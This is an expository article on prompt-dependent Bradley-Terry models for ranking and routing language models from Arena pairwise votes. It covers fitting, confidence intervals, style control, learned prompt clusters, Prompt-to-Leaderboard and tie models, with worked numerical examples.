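# Prompt-dependent Bradley-Terry models for comparing and routing language models, and how to state their uncertainty

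## Pairwise votes, the Bradley-Terry model, and why one score per model is not enough

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request, or prompt. Many prompts have no single correct answer. For example, two summaries of the same article can both be acceptable even though most readers prefer one. A common way to compare models is therefore to show people two models' answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and turn many such votes into a ranking. The ranking usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each language model a single score and predicts votes from the differences between scores. Newer versions let the scores change with the prompt, so the same language models can rank differently on legal questions than on Python code.

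### How Arena collects votes

Most of the public data comes from Arena, a website that the research organization LMSYS opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which was then renamed Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons instead of grades because it is hard to hold many people to one grading standard, and picking the better of two answers does not require one. They supply no prompts, so visitors choose what to ask.

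The site shows the names of the two models only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes do not count toward the ranking if the voter could see the models' names beforehand. The procedure has changed little since 2023. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, describes the same steps, with the site drawing two new models after each vote.

Besides choosing the better answer, Arena voters have long been able to vote "tie" or "both are bad", which are harder to fit into a model of wins and losses. When LMSYS adopted the Bradley-Terry model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss (*Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*, 2023). Some evidence suggests that preferences are the more stable part of the data. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August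 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to its Bradley-Terry fit to account for each bias. The new battles also tend to have longer, harder prompts and more coding, which can shift any score that averages over prompts.

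### From votes to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, long before language models. Write θ_i for the score of model i. Then

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 0.4 gives 59.9%, and a difference of 2 gives 88.1%. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that i beats j.

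The model's main assumption is that log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, then A leads C by 0.8 and should win 69.0% of their votes, even if nobody has compared A with C. This assumption greatly reduces the data needed, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs but only 99 score differences need estimating. It also rules out cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

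The standard way to find the scores is maximum likelihood. Given any set of scores, the formula assigns a probability to each recorded vote. If the votes are treated as independent, the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole record. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of scores that makes this product as large as possible. With only two models, if A wins 599 of 1,000 votes against B, the fitted difference between their scores is 0.4. With many models, usually no set of scores reproduces every pair's win rate exactly, but the fitted scores make each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total.

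Until December 2023, Arena used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. But a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve or decline as a chess player does, and Arena has the complete history of votes. LMSYS therefore switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which ignores the order of the votes, and found the ratings much more stable. Arena also shows some pairs more often than others, for instance to gather votes on new models. To stop these pairs from dominating, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of drawing that pair.

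**Predicted votes depend only on the differences between scores.** Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the votes cannot determine the overall level of the scores, and it has to be set by convention. One convention sets the score of a chosen reference model to zero. Another makes all scores sum to zero. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) recommend the second in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* because it minimizes the total variance of the estimated scores. They also show that a poorly chosen reference model adds its own uncertainty to all the other scores. Under either convention, a score of 0.4 on its own does not show how good a model is.

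**The comparison graph must be connected.** In this graph, each model is a node, and two nodes are joined if someone has compared those models. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the votes contain no information about how a model in one piece would do against a model in another. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) points out that no amount of further voting within the pieces helps. Even in a connected graph, a model that has won every vote has an infinite best-fitting score, because the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows. The exact condition, which goes back to Lester Ford in 1957, is that for every split of the models into two groups, some model in each group has beaten some model in the other. A large leaderboard meets this condition easily, but a small subset of its votes may not.

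Arena publishes scores as points, multiplying each raw score by 400 and adding 1,000 to put it in the familiar range of chess ratings. Arena calls this change "purely cosmetic". The factor of 400 applies to scores based on base-10 logarithms. For the natural-log scores used here, the factor is 400/ln 10, so one unit of score equals about 174 points. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* explains this conversion. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64.0% of votes. A lead of 25 points, or 0.144 in score, corresponds to only about 53.6%, so a gap between first and second place may look more decisive than it is.

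### Three models and two kinds of prompt

In this constructed example, three models, A, B and C, receive only coding and non-coding prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly within each kind. The last column is for an equal mix of the two kinds. Its vote shares are plain averages of the shares for each kind, and its scores are the best single Bradley-Terry fit to those averages, with every pair of models compared equally often.

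| | Non-coding | Coding | Half of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score of A | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| Score of B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Score of C | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.34 |
| A beats B | 59.9% | 33.2% | 46.5% |
| A beats C | 69.0% | 52.5% | 60.7% |
| B beats C | 59.9% | 69.0% | 64.4% |

A is the best choice for non-coding prompts and B is clearly the best for coding. The last column gives global scores, like those on an ordinary leaderboard, and they put B ahead of A by 0.145, or about 25 points. A and B are not nearly equal on any prompt, but someone who reads only that column would think they were, with a slight edge for B.

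Scores sum to zero within each column, so the fall in A's score from 0.4 to −0.2 shows only that A does worse relative to B and C on coding than on prose. It does not show that A writes worse code than prose, because adding any constant to the whole coding column would leave every predicted vote unchanged.

The global order also depends on who uses the site. If coding made up less than about 37% of prompts, A would lead the global ranking, with all three models unchanged. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, ICML) counted 280,000 coding votes among 1.5 million, or 19%, and at that share A would be first. Traffic does shift, as the battles Arena added in 2026 show. The global fit follows *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which averages the win probabilities over the mix of prompts and then fits new Bradley-Terry scores to those averages. Averaging the scores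 directly gives almost the same numbers here (0.10, 0.25 and −0.35), but the two methods don't always agree.

Such reversals also appear in fits to real votes. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) found that the estimated order of five models on Arena changes with prompt length, although the order becomes quite uncertain for long prompts.

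### What a confidence interval covers

Fitted scores come from a finite number of votes, and a different sample of voters would have produced slightly different scores. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, if we repeated the whole collection of votes many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. For the methods used here, this guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it holds in the limit of many votes and only roughly in small samples.

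Suppose people compare A and B directly on the half-and-half traffic. After 100 votes, the interval for B's win rate extends about 10 percentage points on either side of the estimate, much more than B's true edge of 3.5 points over an even split. The margin shrinks to the size of that edge only after nearly 800 votes on this pair. On a real leaderboard, votes against other models also help narrow the interval. In an example fit that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking software, gemini-2.5-pro has 1,124 points (interval 1,118 to 1,131) and grok-4-0709 has 1,093 (interval 1,078 to 1,108).

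The "true value" needs a careful definition when the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately right. Chiang and colleagues define it as the scores that would best fit the entire population of votes, and they use standard errors that remain valid in large samples under that definition. The interval then accounts for random variation in which votes were sampled, but not for differences between prompts. With ten million votes on the half-and-half traffic, the interval around B's 25-point lead would be tiny, and B would still be the wrong choice for every non-coding prompt.

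### Why not a separate leaderboard for each topic?

The obvious remedy is to sort the votes by topic and fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each topic. Arena does this for broad topics. In November 2025 it added leaderboards for eight occupational fields and one for expert-level prompts, which Arena says make up 5.5% of the total.

The approach runs out of votes quickly as topics get narrower. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, the language for querying databases. SQL prompts made up 0.6% of those submitted to Arena, and they estimate that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes. Dividing by 0.006 gives 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total, which they round to around a million. Collecting that many would take months. A leaderboard for one part of SQL, such as joining tables, would need even more votes in total.

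By February 2026, Arena had grown to more than five million votes. If the SQL share has held, some 30,000 of them concern SQL, so a SQL leaderboard is probably feasible now, at least for models that have been on the site for a long time. But new models may have very few SQL votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model joins the leaderboard, and at 0.6%, only about six of those would concern SQL. A model could easily lose all six, in which case its SQL score has no finite estimate.

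Counting votes does not work for a single prompt. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalog page for the Arena data, notes that voters on different pairs of models almost never see the same prompt. The comparison graph for one prompt typically has a single edge with one vote on it.

Prompt-dependent models get around this by pooling. They replace the fixed score θ_i with a function θ_i(x) of the prompt x, so that

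P(i beats j at prompt x) = σ(θ_i(x) − θ_j(x)),

and they estimate the functions from all the votes together. A vote on a Python prompt can then inform the scores for SQL, to the extent that the two kinds of prompt resemble each other in whatever description of prompts the method uses. That description may be a few measured features with linear effects on the scores, or, as in Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a language model may read the prompt and output the scores. As before, the votes settle only differences, now separately at each prompt.

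Such scores have two main uses, ranking models for a particular purpose and routing prompts. A company that wants a model for its own work can average the scores over its own past prompts instead of Arena's traffic. In the example, a software firm would find B far ahead, while a publisher would choose A. A router picks a model for each prompt as it arrives, so in the example it would send coding prompts to B and the rest to A. In January 2025, a router that Frick and colleagues had built from prompt-dependent scores took first place on Arena, 25 points above the best single model, and in February 2026 Arena released its own router, Max. A company choosing one model needs to know the uncertainty of an average over many prompts, whereas a router has to act on the scores for a single prompt, which may have no votes.

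## Fitting scores that depend on a few prompt features

The simplest usable prompt-dependent model makes each score a linear function of a few measured properties of the prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues write it as

θ_i(x) = β_0i + x·β_i.

Here x is a list of d numbers that describe the prompt, such as its length or topic tags coded 0 or 1. The intercept β_0i is model i's score when every feature is zero. Each model also has its own slopes β_i, which give the change in its score per unit of each feature. The constructed example has one feature, which is x = 1 for a coding prompt and x = 0 for any other.

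| Model | Intercept | Coding slope | Score on a coding prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

### From one vote to a fitted model

Fitting this model is ordinary logistic regression. Each vote becomes one row of numbers, with a column for every intercept and every slope. For a vote between models i and j, the row has 1 in i's intercept column and −1 in j's, then x in i's slope columns and −x in j's. All other entries are zero. If the columns hold the intercepts of A, B and C followed by their coding slopes, a vote between A and B on a coding prompt gives

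r = (1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0).

Multiplying each entry by its parameter and adding the products gives 0.4 − 0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7. This is A's score minus B's on coding prompts, so A should win 33.2% of such votes. On a non-coding prompt, the last three entries are zero and the sum is 0.4, so A should win 59.9% of votes.

Let y = 1 if the first model won and y = 0 if the second did, and let β hold all the parameters. The log-likelihood of L votes is

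ℓ(β) = Σ_l [ y_l ln σ(r_l·β) + (1 − y_l) ln(1 − σ(r_l·β)) ].

If B wins the coding vote above, the vote adds ln 0.668 = −0.40 to the sum. If A wins, it adds ln 0.332 = −1.10, which is lower because the model gives that result a lower probability. The sum has no local maxima below its global maximum, so standard software easily finds the maximum likelihood estimate.

As with global scores, the votes determine only differences between models, both in the intercepts and in each feature's slopes. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore require the intercepts, and each feature's slopes, to sum to zero across models. With M models and d features, there are M(d + 1) parameters and d + 1 constraints, which leaves (M − 1)(d + 1) free parameters. The three-model example has 4 free parameters, and the paper's main application, which uses ten models and ten tags on an Arena release of about 140,000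 votes, has 99.

Ten tags can combine in 1,024 ways. A separate leaderboard for each combination would need 9,216 free parameters, while the linear model needs 99. The linear model pools votes across combinations only when there are at least two tags. With a single tag, such as coding, it has as many parameters as two separate leaderboards, and the coding and non-coding votes each determine their own set of score differences.

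The votes also have to vary enough to determine the slopes. If two tags always occur together, more votes cannot separate their effects. If C has never answered a coding prompt, its coding slope is undetermined, and if C has lost every coding vote, its best-fitting slope is minus infinity. One remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. Arena uses one in an extension of the Bradley-Terry model for competitors made of several parts, partly to keep the solution unique when votes are few. But penalizing slopes pulls them toward zero, so a new model with few coding votes will look like a generalist even if it is unusually good or bad at coding.

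### What the zero point and the sum assume

Avelar Menendez and colleagues call the ranking at x = 0 "intrinsic", a term that is easy to misread. When the features are tags, x = 0 is a prompt with none of the tags, which can be quite unlike the average prompt. In the example, A ranks first by intercept, even though B leads on the half-and-half traffic. When the feature is length, x = 0 is an empty prompt.

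Subtracting each feature's mean before fitting makes the intercepts describe the average prompt. When coding makes up half of the traffic, the intercepts become 0.10, 0.25 and −0.35, which are the average scores. The slopes and all predicted votes stay the same.

A more serious assumption is that the effects of tags add up, so that each tag shifts the difference between two models' scores by a fixed amount, whatever other tags the prompt has. Suppose that length favors model B on prose but makes no difference on code. No pair of slopes for "coding" and "long" can express this, so the fitted model is a compromise that is wrong for both kinds of prompt. The usual fix is to add a feature that equals 1 only when both tags are present. But with ten models and ten tags, adding a feature for each of the 45 pairs of tags would raise the number of free parameters from 99 to 504.

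Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe complex coding work with six tags: Code, Complexity, Domain Knowledge, Problem Solving, Real World and Technical Accuracy. Grok-4's estimated rank among the ten models varies from first to ninth on prompts with just one of these tags, but it comes last on prompts with all six. In an additive model, the six-tag score equals the sum of the six single-tag scores minus five times the no-tag score. Grok-4 ranks third with no tags, so this subtraction probably lowers its six-tag rank.

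Grok-4's last place on prompts with all six tags may still be correct. Such prompts may well be more common on Arena than prompts with exactly one tag, in which case the single-tag ranks are less reliable than the six-tag ranks. To check directly, one could rank the models using only votes on six-tag prompts and see whether Grok-4 still comes last.

### Choosing the features

**Length** is easy to compute and adds only M − 1 free parameters to a global fit. However, if each model's score is a straight line in length, any two models can swap places at most once as prompts get longer. A linear effect also means that going from 50 to 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read) changes a score as much as going from 1,950 to 2,000. Using the logarithm of length, or a flexible curve, would relax this equal-step assumption.

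Extrapolating to long prompts is also a problem. As prompts grow longer, the intercepts matter less, and the predicted ranking approaches the order of the slopes alone. In the five-model example of Avelar Menendez and colleagues, none of the differences between length slopes was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the order of those models becomes very uncertain for long prompts.

Topic tags give interpretable slopes, but those slopes depend on how the tags are defined. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its Coding category by removing prompts that merely resembled code, such as markdown, and applied the new rule to old votes too. A coding slope fitted before that change describes a different set of prompts from one fitted after it.

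**Embeddings** can capture finer distinctions. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model bge-base-en-v1.5 produces 768 numbers per text. Using them all as features would take 6,921 free parameters for ten models and about 76,000 for a hundred. Fitting that many parameters requires either a strong penalty or a compressed embedding, and the individual slopes can't be interpreted.

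Another way to save parameters is to assume that performance in different categories reflects a few shared abilities. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) arranges the scores in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each category, and makes each column sum to zero. It assumes that the matrix has low rank, which means that a few underlying factors, such as reasoning or coding ability, generate all its entries. For 100 models and 50 categories, three factors cut the number of free parameters from 4,950 to 438. A model with few legal votes can then get a usable legal score from its results in other categories. However, if a category requires an unusual ability, its scores may end up too similar to those of the other categories.

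### Which votes to count

The basic model has no third outcome, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues drop ties. That can discard a lot of data, since ties made up more than a third of the votes in earlier Arena data. It also changes the scores. Suppose A wins 30 of 100 votes, B wins 20, and 50 are ties. Without the ties, A wins 60% of the votes and its score leads by 0.41. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, A's share is 55% and its lead is 0.20. The figures without ties describe only votes in which someone picked a winner, so they overstate how often users would notice a difference. Other models give ties their own probability.

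Avelar Menendez and colleagues split each multi-turn conversation into separate comparisons and treat them as independent. This yields more rows, but rows from one conversation share a voter, a topic and usually the same two models. Four votes from one conversation therefore carry less information than four votes from different people, and confidence intervals that ignore this tend to be too narrow.

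### Prompt features are not style controls

People use "contextual" for two different additions to the Bradley-Terry model. One is the prompt features described so far. The other is style control, which adjusts for properties of the answers, such as length and formatting.

The two need different kinds of slope. A prompt feature has the same value for both answers in a vote. If all models had the same slope for it, the feature would cancel out of θ_i(x) − θ_j(x) and change no prediction, so it can matter only if the slopes differ between models. The length of an answer, by contrast, usually differs between the two sides of a vote. One slope shared by all models is then enough:

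P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j + γ·z),

where z is the difference in style between i's answer and j's, and γ measures how much voters favor each aspect of style. The scores θ then estimate how the models would compare if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. They still give one ranking for all prompts.

Earlier statistical work also used such measured features, called covariates, but in a different way. According to Avelar Menendez and colleagues, *Uncertainty quantification of MLE for entity ranking with covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2024) uses covariates that describe the competitors and stay fixed across comparisons. For language models, these could be properties such as size. *Statistical ranking with dynamic covariates* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets covariates change between comparisons and applies the model to tennis players over their careers. The task is not the main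 reason rankings change in either paper, but it is when the covariates describe the prompt.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the style control that Arena introduced in August 2024, which adjusts for answer length and for counts of markdown headers, bold text and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 40-token answer than in a 520-token one, and then normalized the result. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. A one-unit increase in the normalized length difference would thus raise a 50% chance of winning to 56.2%. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

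These coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added sentiment and emoji use to the regression, and models with strong emotional appeal, such as Grok-3, dropped in rank.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) applies the same idea to a different source of votes. Users of Scale's chat application occasionally see a second model's answer beside one from the model they are already talking to, with both names hidden. The regression counts ties as half a win and includes a term for the model already in the conversation. Its style features are the differences in token count, markdown formatting and loading time.

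In the raw votes, the left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. With all the style controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the pattern. For example, a slow model may give better answers. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, and some of that fall could come from penalizing the model for better answers. LMSYS raises the same concern about length, since writing out the reasoning can make an answer both longer and better. Only an experiment that varies style while holding content fixed could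 separate the effect of style from that of quality.

Arena's current software, Arena-Rank, includes the basic Bradley-Terry model and an extension for "contextual features". LMArena uses the extension for its style-controlled leaderboards, not to rank models separately for each prompt. Arena-Rank calculates confidence intervals from a formula instead of refitting the model to many resampled sets of votes, which, together with other improvements, makes it more than 30 times faster than the code it replaced. In 2026, Arena added corrections for position and shared organization to battles in ordinary chats. These corrections also apply the same coefficients to all models.

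An analyst can combine the two approaches by replacing θ_i with θ_i(x) and keeping the γ·z term. There is some reason to let γ vary too. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search-based answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned the search leaderboard to the plain model by default. Whether to control for style depends on the purpose. Someone predicting which answer users will choose should leave the effects of style in, because users will see the answers with their style intact.

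### Learning the groups from the votes

Topic labels may group prompts badly. Two mathematics questions can require very different skills, such as simple recall and a long derivation, while questions from different subjects can require the same skill. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (Wu, Silwal and Zhang, 2026) therefore uses comparisons between models to help form the groups. Its method, ECC, gives each of K clusters its own set of Bradley-Terry scores and a center in embedding space. Each prompt belongs partly to every cluster, with weights that sum to one.

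For prompt q and cluster k, the method computes

loss(q, k) = (average of −ln P over the comparisons on q) − λ(x_q·c_k),

where P is the probability that the cluster's scores give to the observed result, x_q is the prompt's embedding and c_k is the cluster's center. The loss is low if the cluster predicts the comparisons well and its prompts have similar texts. The number λ sets the balance between the two. A prompt's weight on cluster k is proportional to exp(−loss/T), and a small T puts most of the weight on the best cluster.

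ECC starts from random weights, fits the centers and scores with them, updates the weights, and repeats until they settle. No step worsens the overall objective, but the procedure may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. To predict a vote, ECC averages the clusters' win probabilities using the prompt's weights.

A new prompt has text but no comparisons. Wu and colleagues obtain one with a "probe", in which two models answer the prompt and a judge decides which answer is better. They tested ECC on three collections of benchmark questions, using automated judges or fixed scoring rules instead of human votes. The table gives the percentage by which ECC with 30 clusters reduces prediction loss compared with a single global Bradley-Terry fit.

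| Method | SPROUT | RouterBench | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding-only clusters, no probe | 10.45 | 6.84 | 0.66 |
| ECC, no probe | 11.55 | 8.25 | 1.25 |
| Embedding-only clusters, with probe | 13.98 | 8.39 | 1.82 |
| ECC, with probe | 26.15 | 31.05 | 21.04 |

Wu and colleagues report that their learned clusters outperform embedding-only clusters by an average of 18.02 percentage points when a probe (one comparison on the new prompt) is available. With only the prompt's text, the advantage averages about 1 point, so the learned clusters are useful mainly when there is a probe.

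ECC also beat human topic labels by an average of 17.64 points on three sets of exam and mathematics questions, but only ECC used a probe. Comparing the labels with a global ranking is more telling, because they gave only small gains over it and made predictions worse on MMLU, a test with 57 subjects. At least on exam questions, knowing the subject may reveal little about which model will do best.

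The probe is probably more informative on these benchmarks than it would be with human voters. When a benchmark scores answers only as right or wrong, if A wins the probe, A was right and B was wrong, so A must win all its other untied comparisons on that question and B must lose all of its own. Human votes don't guarantee this, because another voter might disagree about the same two answers.

The choice of K matters less. Wu and colleagues found that 20 to 50 clusters were enough, and that very large numbers hurt slightly because each cluster then had fewer comparisons. The learned clusters can also help place a new model. With the clusters learned from older models and 100 comparisons for the new one, ECC's gain was 16.3 points higher than that of embedding-only clusters.

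Applying ECC to Arena's votes would be harder because a typical Arena prompt has only one comparison. By default, ECC learns from seven comparisons per prompt, and the smallest number that Wu and colleagues tried was two. With one, the clusters would have to rely more on the text, and each new prompt would still need two extra answers and a judgement before the probe could help.

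## Training a language model to output the scores

A typical Arena prompt has a single vote, which gives ECC little data for each prompt. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L), by Frick and colleagues, can learn from such data. It trains a language model to read a prompt and output one score for each model on the leaderboard. Nobody has to choose tags or clusters beforehand, because the language model learns from the votes which aspects of a prompt affect the ranking.

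### From prompt to scores

Building a P2L model takes three steps:

1. Start with a language model whose developer has already trained it to follow instructions.
2. Remove its output layer, which normally rates every possible next token, and attach a new layer with one output per ranked model.
3. Train the network on votes, treating its outputs as Bradley-Terry scores.

The code for LMArena's *p2l-7b-grk-01112025*, a P2L model with 7 billion parameters, shows how the new layer works. The input includes a special marker token, and the layer reads only the list of numbers that the network computes at that marker. If h(x) is this list for prompt x, the score of model i is

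θ_i(x) = b_i + w_i·h(x),

where b_i and w_i are parameters of the new layer. This is the linear formula from the previous section with h(x) in place of the measured features. The difference is that training also changes h(x), so the network can pick up distinctions between prompts that no one thought to tag. A single pass over the prompt produces all the scores.

Suppose A and B compete on a coding prompt early in training, when the network gives them equal scores and predicts a 50% chance that A wins. If B wins, the training step lowers A's score and raises B's, each in proportion to the error of 0.5. Later, when the network gives A a 33.2% chance, the error is 0.332 if B wins and 0.668, in the other direction, if A wins. If A wins 33.2% of votes on such prompts, the updates cancel on average and the scores settle. One vote per prompt is therefore enough, as long as the network treats many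 prompts as similar. The vote doesn't directly change C's score, but that score may still move because all the outputs share h(x).

### Scoring models before they answer

The more common way to train a neural network on votes is to build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Ranking 100 language models on a new prompt with a reward model requires generating 100 answers first, whereas P2L ranks them from the prompt alone.

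The drawback is that P2L's scores don't reflect whether a particular answer turned out well. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) give some idea of how much this matters in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They fitted a model of user preferences to about 115,000 Arena votes and used it to simulate choices among ten language models. Picking the answer that the average user would like best, after seeing all ten answers, won 53% of the time against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. Picking a model from the prompt alone won only 50% of the time.

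Their prompt-only method first predicts each answer's accuracy and style from an embedding of the prompt. P2L learns from the votes directly, so it may do better, but any method that works from the prompt alone would face part of the same difficulty. Fradkin and colleagues found that repeated answers by one model to the same prompt differ in value by about as much as the advantage a router tries to exploit. Picking the best of ten Gemini answers worked slightly better than picking from one answer by each of ten models (56% against 54% over the full set of prompts). Much of the benefit of seeing the answers may therefore come from picking one that happened to turn out well.

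Reward models can also evaluate a new language model before people have voted on its answers, whereas P2L has no output for a new model until someone adds one and trains it on votes. In 2026, Arena described AutoEval, which has a new model answer prompts from live battles and uses a reward model to vote on the results. For models released after April 2026, when the reward model's training data ended, the rank correlation between AutoEval's scores and scores from human votes was above 0.98.

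### Ties and pairs of bad answers

Plain Bradley-Terry has no place for ties, so Frick and colleagues also train versions of P2L with other vote models. One is the Rao-Kupper model, which dates from 1967. Writing φ_i for e^(θ_i), the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B is φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B). Rao-Kupper adds a number η, at least 1, that makes winning harder:

P(A wins) = φ_A/(φ_A + ηφ_B)

P(B wins) = φ_B/(φ_B + ηφ_A)

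The remaining probability goes to a tie. With η = 1 there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equally good models tie 20% of the time with η = 1.5 and a third of the time with η = 2. P2L outputs η for each prompt along with the scores, so it can predict more ties on some prompts than on others.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) treats ties in two other ways. One is to split each tie equally between the models, as LMSYS did. The other is the Davidson model, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to √(φ_Aφ_B). Under Davidson, A's share of the decisive votes is still φ_A/(φ_A + φ_B), so dropping the ties does not bias the scores. Dropping them does bias the scores under Rao-Kupper. For example, if A leads by 0.4 and η is 1.5, A wins 61.8% of the decisive votes instead of 59.9%, and a Bradley-Terry fit to those votes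 alone would put the lead at 0.48.

None of these models distinguishes two good answers from two bad ones. The grounded Rao-Kupper model does, by adding a fictitious "bad" model whose score is always zero, so that its φ is 1:

P(A wins) = φ_A/(φ_A + ηφ_B + 1)

P(B wins) = φ_B/(φ_B + ηφ_A + 1)

P(both bad) = 1/(φ_A + φ_B + 1)

The remaining probability is that of an ordinary tie. When η = 1, this is a three-way contest among A, B and the fictitious model. The table shows the predictions when A's score is 0.4 higher than B's and η = 1.5, first with low scores and then with both scores raised by 2.

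| | Grounded, scores 0.4 and 0 | Grounded, scores 2.4 and 2 | Rao-Kupper, either pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins | 37.4% | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| B wins | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.9% |
| Tie | 10.4% | 17.5% | 19.3% |
| Both bad | 28.6% | 5.2% | n/a |

In this model, raising both scores by 2 cuts the predicted share of "both bad" votes from 28.6% to 5.2%, whereas in the other models it changes nothing. The votes therefore determine the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Two language models that both score zero on a prompt would get "both bad" a third of the time. If every language model scores low on some kind of prompt, users tend to reject whatever answers they get to it, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores cannot show.

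This absolute meaning still depends on what voters expect. Lowering every score by 0.15 has the same effect on predicted votes as raising the fictitious model's score by 0.15, so we cannot tell from the votes whether answers are worse or users are fussier. Fradkin and colleagues attribute such differences to users and let the appeal of "both bad" vary with the prompt. They found it was 0.15 higher on prompts one standard deviation further toward those where long, heavily formatted answers win. Expectations also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that voters chose "both are bad" more often each month for pairs of models that had not changed. A grounded score from 2023 is therefore hard to compare with one from 2026, even for the same version of a model.

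### How well P2L predicts votes

Frick and colleagues trained P2L on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models, starting from language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained for one epoch, using each vote once, so the network had little opportunity to memorize individual votes.

They then tested the networks on 41,507 votes, involving 34 models, that they had kept out of training. P2L predicted these votes better than the global leaderboard did, measured again by the average of −ln P over the votes.

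Improvements on this measure tend to look small because people disagree, so even the true probabilities leave most of the loss. In the constructed example, when half the prompts are about coding, always predicting 50% for votes between A and B gives a loss of 0.693, and the global scores give 0.691. Using the true probabilities for each kind of prompt lowers the loss to 0.654, only about 5% below that of the global scores, even though it reverses the choice of model for half of the prompts.

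More votes and larger networks both lowered P2L's loss. Frick and colleagues describe the improvement as a power law, similar to the one language models follow. In such a law, each doubling of data or size cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about the same factor, so each further doubling lowers the loss by a smaller amount. LMArena later trained a production version in four days on an NVIDIA GB200 system, according to NVIDIA.

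A network that reads the whole prompt seems most useful when broad categories do not separate the models. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) compared five strong models from Arena's release of 140,000 votes, using a classifier to put each prompt in a category. No model consistently dominated another within a category. But the training set had only 2,493 votes, or about 250 per pair of models before dividing them by category, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed. The models may also be close on most prompts, in which case P2L would find little difference between them either.

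### A leaderboard for a set of prompts

P2L can rank models for a set of prompts, such as a company's customer questions, without any votes on those prompts. Frick and colleagues use P2L to predict each pair of models' win probability on each prompt, then refit the scores to those probabilities in the same way as for the half-and-half scores in the three-model example.

Averaging the scores would be simpler and made almost no difference in that example, but it can put the wrong model first. Suppose model A leads B by 3 in log-odds on 30% of prompts and trails by 1 on the other 70%. A's average lead is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2, which would correspond to winning 55% of votes. But A wins 95.3% of votes on the first group and 26.9% on the second, or 47.4% overall. Refitting gives A a score 0.10 below B's, which is the right order if the goal is to rank models by how often users will prefer them.

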